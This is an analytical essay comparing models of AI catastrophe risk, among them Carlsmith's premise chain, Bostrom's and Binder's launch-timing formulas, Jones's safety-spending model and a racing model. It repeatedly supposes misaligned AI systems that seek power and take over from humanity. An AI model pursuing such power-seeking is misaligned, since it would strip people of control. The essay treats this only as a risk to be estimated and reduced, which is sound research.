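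Two sources give some evidence on the size of the bias. Soares estimated the risk at 77% using three steps and 69% using six. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's chain that takes the invention of advanced AI as given. Asked directly for the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, they gave an average of 23.2%, while their averages for the separate steps multiply to 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The survey was informal, and comparing group averages is a rough test. Still, splitting the question lowered the answer by between a tenth and a quarter in these cases, whereas Soares's three-step answer is about 17 times Carlsmith's.

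Most of that gap is a disagreement about the world. Soares gives an 85% chance that the systems arrive, 95% that alignment is the harder path, and 95% that misaligned systems then disempower humanity. Carlsmith's estimates are 65%, 35% and 20%, so the two differ by factors of 1.3, 2.7 and almost 5. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so he considers a useful warning unlikely. If one came, he expects governments to waste it, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. Carlsmith finds the pandemic example fairly compelling, but thinks a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international coordination.

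Optimism about remedies lowers other people's estimates. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's own values and got 3%, which he then thought should be closer to 4%.

Yudkowsky's more specific objection, that Carlsmith saw only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, makes little difference to the estimate. Raising the premise's probability to 100% would increase the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Another commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that the report commits the multiple-stage fallacy but corrected his reading of the premise, which concerns strong incentives to build APS systems in particular.

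### What happens when a step fails

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assigns no risk to worlds in which one of the steps is false. Carlsmith acknowledges that this makes his figure a lower bound. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. If the risk in all the worlds outside his chain were 10%, the total would be nearly 15%.

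The same assumption can inflate the risk when a modeller starts from the conditions for survival. Soares gives an example, with numbers that he says are not his own. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment turns out to be fairly easy (75%) and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently (60%). Multiplying these cautious-looking estimates gives a 22.5% probability of survival, and so a p(doom) of 77.5%.

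Carlsmith answers that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold. If they had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, p(doom) would fall to 54%. The arithmetic is correct in both chains, but the modeller chooses which outcome needs a list of conditions and which happens by default, and that choice can matter more than any single estimate.

### Steps that share a cause

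Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes full account of the earlier steps, which people find hard to do. Suppose that alignment and control are either both hard or both easy, with equal probability. Each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance in the hard case and a 10% chance in the easy case. Someone who looks at the steps separately would give each one 50% and multiply to get 12.5%, but the correct figure is 36.5%. If the first step has happened, the hard case is probably the true one, so the second step has an 82% chance. If the second has happened too, the third has an 89% chance.

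Soares argues that estimates should become extreme in this way as a chain goes on. Carlsmith's don't, and his estimate for the fifth premise falls back to 40%. Carlsmith has considered raising it, since a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from rogue AI may well be unable to stop it. He would rather find the common cause and make it a premise, and he suggests a fast takeoff or general incompetence in governments. But he sees little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when the systems arrive or how well society responds.

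Some models place several layers of protection between humanity and doom. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the relationships between these layers make the probability that all of them fail higher than the low value that someone with no opinion about any of them might expect.

### Wording and order

The probability assigned to "misalignment" also depends on how a modeller divides the chain into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's premises so that misaligned goals and power-seeking are separate claims, whereas Carlsmith counts only misalignment that leads to power-seeking. A system that has misaligned goals but does not seek power would satisfy the review's misalignment claim but not Carlsmith's premise, so a reader could reasonably assign 90% to the first and 40% to the second.

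The order of the steps does not affect the product if each estimate is conditional on the steps before it, but it changes what each estimate means. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, p₃ is the probability of misalignment among only those systems that have taken over. Suppose 20% of advanced systems would be misaligned, and that these take over 90% of the time, while people hand control to aligned ones 40% of the time. Then p₂, the probability of takeover, is 50%, and p₃ is 36%. A reader who entered 20% for p₃ would put the risk from initial misalignment at 10% instead of 18%.

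This also qualifies the comparison between halving p₂ and halving p₃. Growiec and Prettner give two reasons to expect a takeover: competition pushes people to delegate decisions, and AI systems may seek power for themselves. Better alignment should reduce this power-seeking. In the example, cutting the share of misaligned systems to 10% also lowers p₂ from 50% to 45%. Changing p₃ while holding p₂ fixed therefore understates what successful alignment research would achieve.

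### Point estimates and spread

Bates's main argument is that averages conceal disagreement. Bates uses a method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. For each step of the chain, Bates picked one survey answer at random, multiplied the picks together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. A single very low answer makes the product tiny however high the other answers are, because no probability exceeds one.

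Bates reports 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk and concludes that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world. The first claim does not follow from the simulation, because the 1.6% comes from a geometric mean of the odds, which very small risks lower sharply. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world faces a 2% risk or a 50% risk. The overall chance of catastrophe is 26%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 12.5%. In Bates's results, 5% of cases have a risk of at least 50%, and these cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average risk, which is more than the reported 1.6%.

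Mixing answers from different people creates a further problem because it loses the connection between each person's answers, including any common cause that person had in mind. If one person gives 90% for each of three steps and another gives 10%, their individual totals are 73% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. Drawing the answer for each step at random from either person gives an average total of 12.5%.

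The spread can still affect what to do. Bates compares strategies for safe and dangerous worlds and argues for more research into which kind we live in. A measure that isn't justified at an average risk might be well worth taking if evidence pointed to a dangerous world. The essay's summary identifies the difficulty of alignment as the best early clue to which world this is, but its results favour the question of whether people could contain a misaligned system.

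### The MTAIR model

The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a visual modelling program. Users set the six probabilities with sliders and can compare the resulting risk estimate with those of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate is about 9%. The model can also fit a curve to the spread of the reviewers' estimates for each premise, and these curves imply that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%.

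The MTAIR modellers used this feature to test Bates's argument. Starting from Carlsmith's 5% estimate, they made every premise more uncertain. The median result fell to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed. They also noticed that if the chain instead lists conditions for survival, more uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely. They concluded that the apparent change in risk was not real, since greater uncertainty cannot make the world both safer and more dangerous.

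They explain that the method works for the Fermi paradox because the question there is how likely it is that the galaxy contains no other civilisation that humans could contact, and a wider spread in the estimated number makes zero more likely. The chance of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, is the average over all the possibilities, and a wider spread does not change that average if the steps are independent.

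MTAIR's model assumes that the steps in the chain are independent, so the objection that they share causes applies to it. The modellers acknowledge that the correlations are probably not zero. They think a modeller should be uncertain whether to list the conditions for doom or for survival, and should compare both kinds of chain, but they have built only Carlsmith's, which lists the conditions for doom. They also sketch a shorter version with three steps, in which advanced AI arrives, alignment is hard, and a misaligned system takes over.

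Another feature lets users combine the chain's estimate with one based on broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe or the fact that humans displaced other species. If the chain gives 5% and the broader considerations give 1%, a weighted average is 4% when the chain has three times the weight and 3% when the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model favoured equal weights. Combining the estimates guards against unnoticed flaws in the chain, but the choice of weights is also a judgement.

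Workshop participants also found problems with the wording of the premises. They pointed out that even if alignment is hard, some developers might manage it, and their aligned systems might help defend against misaligned ones. Anyone estimating the later premises therefore has to average over worlds with and without such defenders. The trillion-dollar stage also fitted some scenarios badly, since an AI could gain control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Several participants wanted to split the third premise, separating the chance that someone builds a misaligned system from the difficulty of building an aligned one.

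### No clock

A chain can have a deadline, as Carlsmith's does, but nothing in it changes with time. This makes it a poor guide to whether society should pause. Suppose a ten-year pause lowers the chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070 from 65% to 50%. The total falls from 5.1% to 4.0%. But some of the systems may arrive in the 2070s instead, and the calculation doesn't count the danger they bring then.

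If we drop the deadline and assume that the systems arrive eventually, the risk is 7.9% with or without the pause. Whether the pause raises or lowers the estimate then depends on the modeller's guess about how it would change another premise. If ten more years of research lowered the third premise from 40% to 30%, the risk would fall to 5.9%. If less careful developers caught up during the pause and the premise rose to 45%, the risk would be 8.9%.

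A total of 5% by 2070 is also consistent with either a one-time risk at launch or one that recurs for as long as the systems run.

Soares's three probabilities don't include an estimate of how much an extra year before advanced AI would reduce the risk, although for him more time is perhaps the most valuable thing a policy could provide. He attributes most of humanity's chance of survival to the possibility that "we have more time than I expect", and would give much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070. Calculating the effect of an extra year requires a rule for how quickly the risk falls as people keep working on safety.

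## Misalignment as a one-time launch risk that falls with waiting

The simplest rule is that the risk of a launch falls by the same proportion every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people face other dangers in the meantime, so the modeller looks for the date that balances the two. Binder's 2021 model and Bostrom's 2026 paper both take this approach and use nearly the same equations. Even with identical facts about AI, however, the best wait under one can be four times as long as under the other.

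### Binder's rule

Binder supposes that humanity faces a background extinction rate, h, from causes such as nuclear war and bioweapons. Society can build a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to maximise the probability of the good outcome,

W(t) = S(t) × P(t)

where S(t) is the probability that humanity survives until a launch at time t, and P(t) is the probability that a system launched then is aligned. Each year of waiting shrinks S by the proportion h and raises P. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in P has fallen to h.

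If the launch risk falls at a rate r, this rule means that society should launch once the risk is down to h/(h + r), where h is the background rate of extinction. In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background rate is 0.1% a year, so the threshold is about 1%. Starting from a launch risk of 50%, society would wait about 38 years. It should launch eventually, however dangerous the system, because a constant background risk makes extinction certain in the end.

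Binder also warns that spreading a safety technique could increase the total risk. A government that fears for its own survival will accept a more dangerous launch than humanity should. If it estimates a 1% yearly risk to its survival, it will launch once the launch risk falls below about 9%. A published technique that cuts the launch risk from 15% to 8% would therefore lead the government to launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk falls to 1%.

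But in Binder's equations, the same government would have launched about five years later anyway, when the risk had fallen to 9%. Publishing the technique therefore raises the total risk only if something during those five years, such as a treaty, would have prevented the later launch.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts from the fact that everyone now alive will die, and that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He takes a "person-affecting" view, focusing on people already alive.

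His first model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability p of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 - p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97%. The limit depends heavily on the size of the prize. If success added only 20 years of life, it would be 33%.

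When a reader objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises and leaves out much that matters. He also conceded that he had chosen the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily.

In these models, p is the probability of extinction, which may differ from the probability of misalignment. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be above 97%, perhaps 100%. But the formula gives a failed launch a value of zero, and another reader pointed out that some failures, such as permanent servitude, could be worse than death. If a failed launch instead had a value of minus 700 years of good life, the highest tolerable probability of failure would drop to 65%.

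### The timing formula

The second model lets society choose the date. The launch risk after t years of waiting is

p(t) = p₀e^(-rt)

and the wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ - m₁)]

- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the continuous rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = -ln(1 - g), so 10% a year gives an r of 0.105.
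- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, society should launch at once. At p₀ = 50%, the formula gives:

| Safety progress | r | Value in brackets | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.010 | 0.72 | none | 50% |
| 10% a year | 0.105 | 2.68 | 9.4 years | 19% |
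| 90% a year | 2.303 | 47.9 | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress reduces a 50% launch risk by 1% of its value each year, waiting one year lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch. This loss of about 1.2 points is larger than the gain, so waiting isn't worthwhile.

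If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting removes five percentage points of risk for the same loss from deaths during the wait. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, while the loss grows because more of the people who die waiting would have survived a launch. The yearly gain and loss are equal when the risk reaches 19%. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it reaches 5% after one year and about 1% eight months later, so further waiting gains little. The longest worthwhile wait from a 50% starting risk is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

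Bostrom's results for other starting risks follow the same pattern:

| Safety progress | p₀ = 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 0.1% a year | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% a year | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% a year | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
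| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the error, and the formula gives 31.4.

If the model's recommended wait is three years today, it will be shorter next year. The formula is equivalent to launching once the risk falls to a fixed threshold, (m₀ - m₁)/(m₀ + r), and each year of progress brings the risk closer to that threshold. This answers another reader's concern that the model might recommend the same three-year wait again next year.

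### When values decide the date

Bostrom then adds value assumptions one at a time. For a starting risk of 50%, the best wait changes as follows:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | 1% a year | 10% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | now | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | now | 6.7 years | 1.5 years |
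| Mild risk aversion about length of life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 1.6 years |

If safety improves quickly, people with quite different values should give nearly the same advice about when to launch. If it improves by 1% a year, applying a discount rate that many economists would consider ordinary changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years, and also assuming a better life after launch changes it back to launching now. Nobody has measured how fast safety improves, so it is unclear how much these disagreements about values matter in practice.

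With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, launching immediately would be justified only if the risk were below 34%, even if life after launch were infinitely good. Above 34%, a short wait improves the odds of reaching that life enough to outweigh the deaths and delay.

The averages also hide conflicts between people. Under the basic formula, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is about four months for someone who expects to live another 10 years and almost 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off usually favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

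### A burst of safety progress

Bostrom's multiphase model drops the earlier model's assumptions that society could launch today and that safety improves at a constant rate. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they deploy it.

He expects safety to improve fastest at the start of the pause. Researchers can then study the real system instead of its predecessors, probe it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to speed up their work. Later they run out of easy problems. In his scenarios the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year in Phase 1, and in Phase 2 it falls as follows:

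| Part of the pause | Length | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% a year |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% a year |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% a year |
| 2d | no limit | 2% a year |

The first 1.3 years of the pause remove almost half of the remaining risk, and the next five years remove much less. In most scenarios the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a few years.

Suppose the system is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the starting risk is 50%. The optimal policy in the model is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, which brings the risk down to 20%. If society can also speed up development, the optimal policy is to get the system immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 26%. The risk is six points higher, but the system arrives five years earlier. Bostrom's phrase for this advice, "swift to harbor, slow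 to berth", means developing the system quickly and then taking time before launching it.

This advice depends heavily on the assumed burst. His table of recommended pauses covers eight scenarios and seven levels of risk, and 44 of its entries are above zero. In 32 of those, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed parts ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, so its length comes almost directly from the dates at which he made progress slow down. If progress were a steady 5% a year with no burst, a society that could launch today at a 50% risk should wait about six years under the same values, or longer with risk aversion.

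The burst is plausible, because testing a finished system should teach researchers things they can't learn from its predecessors. But Bostrom offers no measurements of the burst's size, and in the model it is equally large however hastily developers reach Phase 2. If a rushed company reached Phase 2 with worse tools for studying its system, hurrying would be less attractive.

Waiting is also difficult in practice, because someone has to hold a finished system for months without deploying it. Bostrom finds a pause least problematic when the leading developer gives up some of its lead. He says that leads are currently a few months, which might cover the first part of the pause but not the second. A longer pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate.

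He also worries that a government moratorium might push development into the military or become permanent, and that an international ban would need intrusive enforcement or leave the field to countries that refused to join. The models include none of these dangers and treat the launch date as something a single decision-maker can set. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

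### Other ways to live longer

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom tests this by letting the death rate change when Phase 2 begins. With the system already available and a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years if the death rate stays the same. If the death rate fell at once to 1/1,400 a year, the best pause would be 18 years. With that lower death rate and a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be about 34 years. If the death rate instead doubled, perhaps because weaker AI had spread bioweapons, the best pause would be 2.6 years.

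One reader objected that the paper treats medical progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine, or better cryonics (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them), would justify longer waits. He thinks progress on longevity has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come late.

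Despite his reply, every table outside these tests still assumes that people will go on dying at today's rate until launch. A reader who expects major advances against ageing within 20 years should favour a later launch than those tables suggest.

### Counting only existing people

Binder and Bostrom use almost the same threshold, but they count different deaths as the harm from waiting. Binder's threshold is h/(h + r), where h is the annual risk of human extinction, 0.1% in the example. If we ignore the very small death rate after launch, the threshold in Bostrom's timing formula becomes m₀/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the rate at which individual people die, 2.5% a year.

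With a starting risk of 50%, progress of 10% a year and Binder's background rate, the two rules lead to very different outcomes:

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today reaches a safe launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9.4 years (Bostrom) | 19% | 64% | 81% |
| After 38 years (Binder) | 1% | 38% | 95% |

Deciding which of the last two columns should guide policy requires a value judgement. Someone who cares only about people alive today should choose the second row, and someone who cares only about humanity's survival should choose the third.

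Most of the published criticism concerns this choice. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, objected that counting healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to live happy lives, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also predicted that people would use the paper to argue for acceleration and fall back on its disclaimers when challenged.

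Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for society's decisions. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. He also said almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily.

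Bostrom answered that he considers the person-affecting view only one element of a more complicated ethics. He thinks it useful to study the elements separately, as he did with future generations in earlier papers. He agreed that love for one's children favours a later launch, but pointed out that love for one's parents favours an earlier one. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on present comforts than on preventing climate change.

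Habryka accepted that governments don't weigh future people equally, but replied that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and the difference greatly changes the model's results. One reader tested this by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of extinction falls from about 19% to 6%.

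The sacrifice has such a large effect because expected lifespan changes very little near its maximum, so moving the launch date by several years shortens existing people's expected lives only slightly. The reader found that every wait in the table grew by at least four years. The recommendation to launch within months therefore depends on giving future generations practically no weight. A policymaker who gives them even modest weight should not rely on it.

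The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, raises a different objection, that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks anyone planning to launch superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, following the model would go against the wishes of the people it is supposed to benefit.

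Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly answers this objection. In the surgery comparison, an analysis of the odds can inform the patient's decision without replacing it. But a launch, unlike a patient's choice of surgery, imposes the risk on people who would have refused it. Haggstrom also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later work.

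Another dispute concerned a footnote in the paper that allows p(doom) to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The go/no-go model therefore assigns the same value to a 97% chance of killing everyone as to certainly killing 97% of people. One reader argued that nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, and that anyone who cares at all about future generations should find the gamble even worse, because it could leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people at random may be worse than allowing technology to continue, even if the expected deaths are equal, and that killing 97% of people also creates extreme inequality between those who live and those who die. His equations leave out both of these moral considerations.

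### One launch and a steady fall

The model also assumes that all the danger from AI comes from a single event. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, because companies could introduce superintelligence through many small advances and deployments, but he expects the main considerations to apply in that case too.

A risk that continues after launch changes the results. If even a successful launch leaves a 0.5% chance of extinction each year, life expectancy after launch falls from 1,400 years to 175, and the highest tolerable risk in the go/no-go model falls from 97% to 77%. When the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.6 years, because a successful launch brings a smaller benefit and there is less to gain from reaching it sooner.

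Another strong assumption is that risk falls steadily, which implies that enough waiting can make the launch as safe as anyone likes. If half of a 50% risk came from problems that no research could solve, and the other half fell by 10% a year, the best wait would drop to 5.6 years and the risk at launch would still be 39%. A pessimist about alignment might then favour an earlier launch than an optimist. People who never want to launch need a further reason, such as concern for future generations.

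Waiting could even make the launch more dangerous. Bostrom mentions that if computing hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. The timing formula can't represent this, or the earlier case of less careful developers catching up, because it assumes the risk can only fall.

### Progress without effort

In these equations, the risk falls because time passes. The number of researchers working on alignment in a given year makes no difference unless the modeller changes r, the rate at which risk falls, by hand. Yet making the risk fall faster can do far more good than choosing the right launch date.

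If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, waiting for the best date instead of launching now raises a living person's chance of reaching a safe launch from 50% to 64%. If progress cut the risk by 50% a year, the best wait would be only 3.9 years, the risk at launch would be about 3%, and the person's chance would rise to 88%. Humanity's prospects would also improve, so people who disagree about how much weight to give future generations could all support faster progress. The timing models leave out how much that progress would cost.

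## Misalignment as a level set by spending or care

In some models, someone chooses the level of danger from misalignment. A single planner does this by setting a safety budget, while competing developers do it by deciding how many safety precautions to skip.

### One planner with a budget

Jones opens his 2025 paper by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so he builds a model to estimate how much to spend on reducing AI risk.

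A planner gives up some consumption for T years to lower a one-time risk at the end of them. The best share of income to spend, b, satisfies

b/(1 - b) = η × δ × v

- η is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the risk that remains.
- v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones considers 0.01, 1% and 180 to be cautious values. Even so, their product implies that a country should spend 1.8% of its income on making AI safe.

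The full calculation also needs a rate at which money lowers the risk. Jones expresses it through ξ, the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate, and sets ξ at 0.5. In his baseline the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, so spending a year's GDP would cut it to 0.75%. With ten years to prepare, the model's optimum is 15.8% of GDP every year. The other rows change one assumption at a time:

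| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. At ξ = 0.8, the planner spends less than in the baseline because a smaller sum removes most of the risk that money can remove.

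Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

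### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These percentages look too high by the model's own figures. A year's GDP in the United States is about $85,000 per person. In the baseline, spending that much lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The cost exceeds the benefit, yet the model's optimum is to spend almost 1.6 years' GDP over the decade.

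The mismatch seems to come from the length of the period. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost. If the planner pays in all ten years, the best budget in the baseline is zero.

His condition for a zero budget makes this easy to check. Spending nothing is best if

ξ × T × W < 1

where W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. To get a zero, Jones has to make the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness about five times smaller. Counting the full cost removes T from the condition, and the baseline then gives 0.3.

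With ten years to prepare, the correction has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. The 15.8% budget would be right for an initial risk of 10%, and the 8.3% budget for a risk of 5%. These are the two medians from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, so anyone who accepts the survey can still defend spending on the scale he recommends. But he also argues, in Gilson's article, that a 1% risk justifies very large sums, which doesn't follow from his baseline. At his assumed effectiveness, the risk has to exceed about 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile, unless the planner also values future generations. Counting one future generation brings the baseline budget back to just under 3% of GDP.

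### What the first dollars buy

The result that optimal spending is zero also depends on the shape of the curve. In the exponential formula, each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk, so an assumption about the effect of spending a whole year's GDP also determines the effect of the first $100 billion. At ξ = 0.5, the first $100 billion would remove about 0.23% of the removable risk.

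In slides from August 2025, Jones calls a budget of $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". With a 1% initial risk and lives worth $10 million, the money pays for itself if it removes about 0.6% of the removable risk. That is more than the formula allows, but still a modest requirement. Researchers can start with the cheapest and most promising work, so the first $100 billion could easily reduce risk more per dollar than a $30 trillion budget would on average. If early spending reduced risk steeply enough, the best budget would never be zero.

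There is very little evidence about the curve. Jones gives no data for ξ, and in his simulations it can take almost any value from 0 to 0.99. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) assumes that safety follows a power law in computing power, a curve that does start steeply. It cites two papers that found this pattern on some safety benchmarks, but adds that there is far less research on how safety scales than on how performance scales. Even with good benchmark data, we would not know how much a given improvement in scores lowers the probability of a catastrophe.

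A newer planner model has the same gap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's worked example, with its 75% chance of catastrophe, to a single lab. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. The cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases because Gan assumes that safety knowledge reduces the hazard by the same proportion, whatever its size. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from risk judgments, not as estimates.

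### Who should pay, and when

Jones's planner takes the money for safety from consumption. A lab can also take it from capability research, which slows development. Gan compares these two options by the services customers lose. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to danger at each level and delays the finished system.

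The better source of computing power for extra safety work depends on what happens to the research computers once development ends. If they can serve customers immediately, delaying development loses a lot, and the computing power should come from what is now used to serve customers. If they can't, some should come from capability research too. The lab's current spending also matters, because the same cut delays development by fewer months when the research budget is large. Gan's answer changes when research takes about 64% of computing power. According to its 2026 accounts, one frontier lab spent at least 73% of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers, which would make capability research the better source.

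Gan also finds that safety spending should come early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. In some growth models, by contrast, resources should shift towards safety as society grows richer. The difference comes largely from assumptions about how long the danger lasts. In Gan's model the danger ends with the takeoff, so knowledge gained late protects against little of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, who can also give up consumption for safety, faces danger for as long as technology remains risky.

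### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* the developers choose the level of safety themselves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
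4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 - E if a rival's AI works, where E measures the enmity between teams. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when E = 1, and the teams don't care who wins when E = 0. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

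Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × E more than a rival's win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(E × n)

so the risk is 1 - μ/(En), or zero if μ is at least En. Adding teams raises the risk because a team's caution only matters if it wins. With ten competitors, a careful team will probably lose and get no benefit from its care.

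If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s - Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s - Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 - E)s, where E is enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/E, so if the leader is any safer than that, the second team has an incentive to overtake. At maximum enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can have a safety level of at most 20%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises that limit to 40%.

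The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

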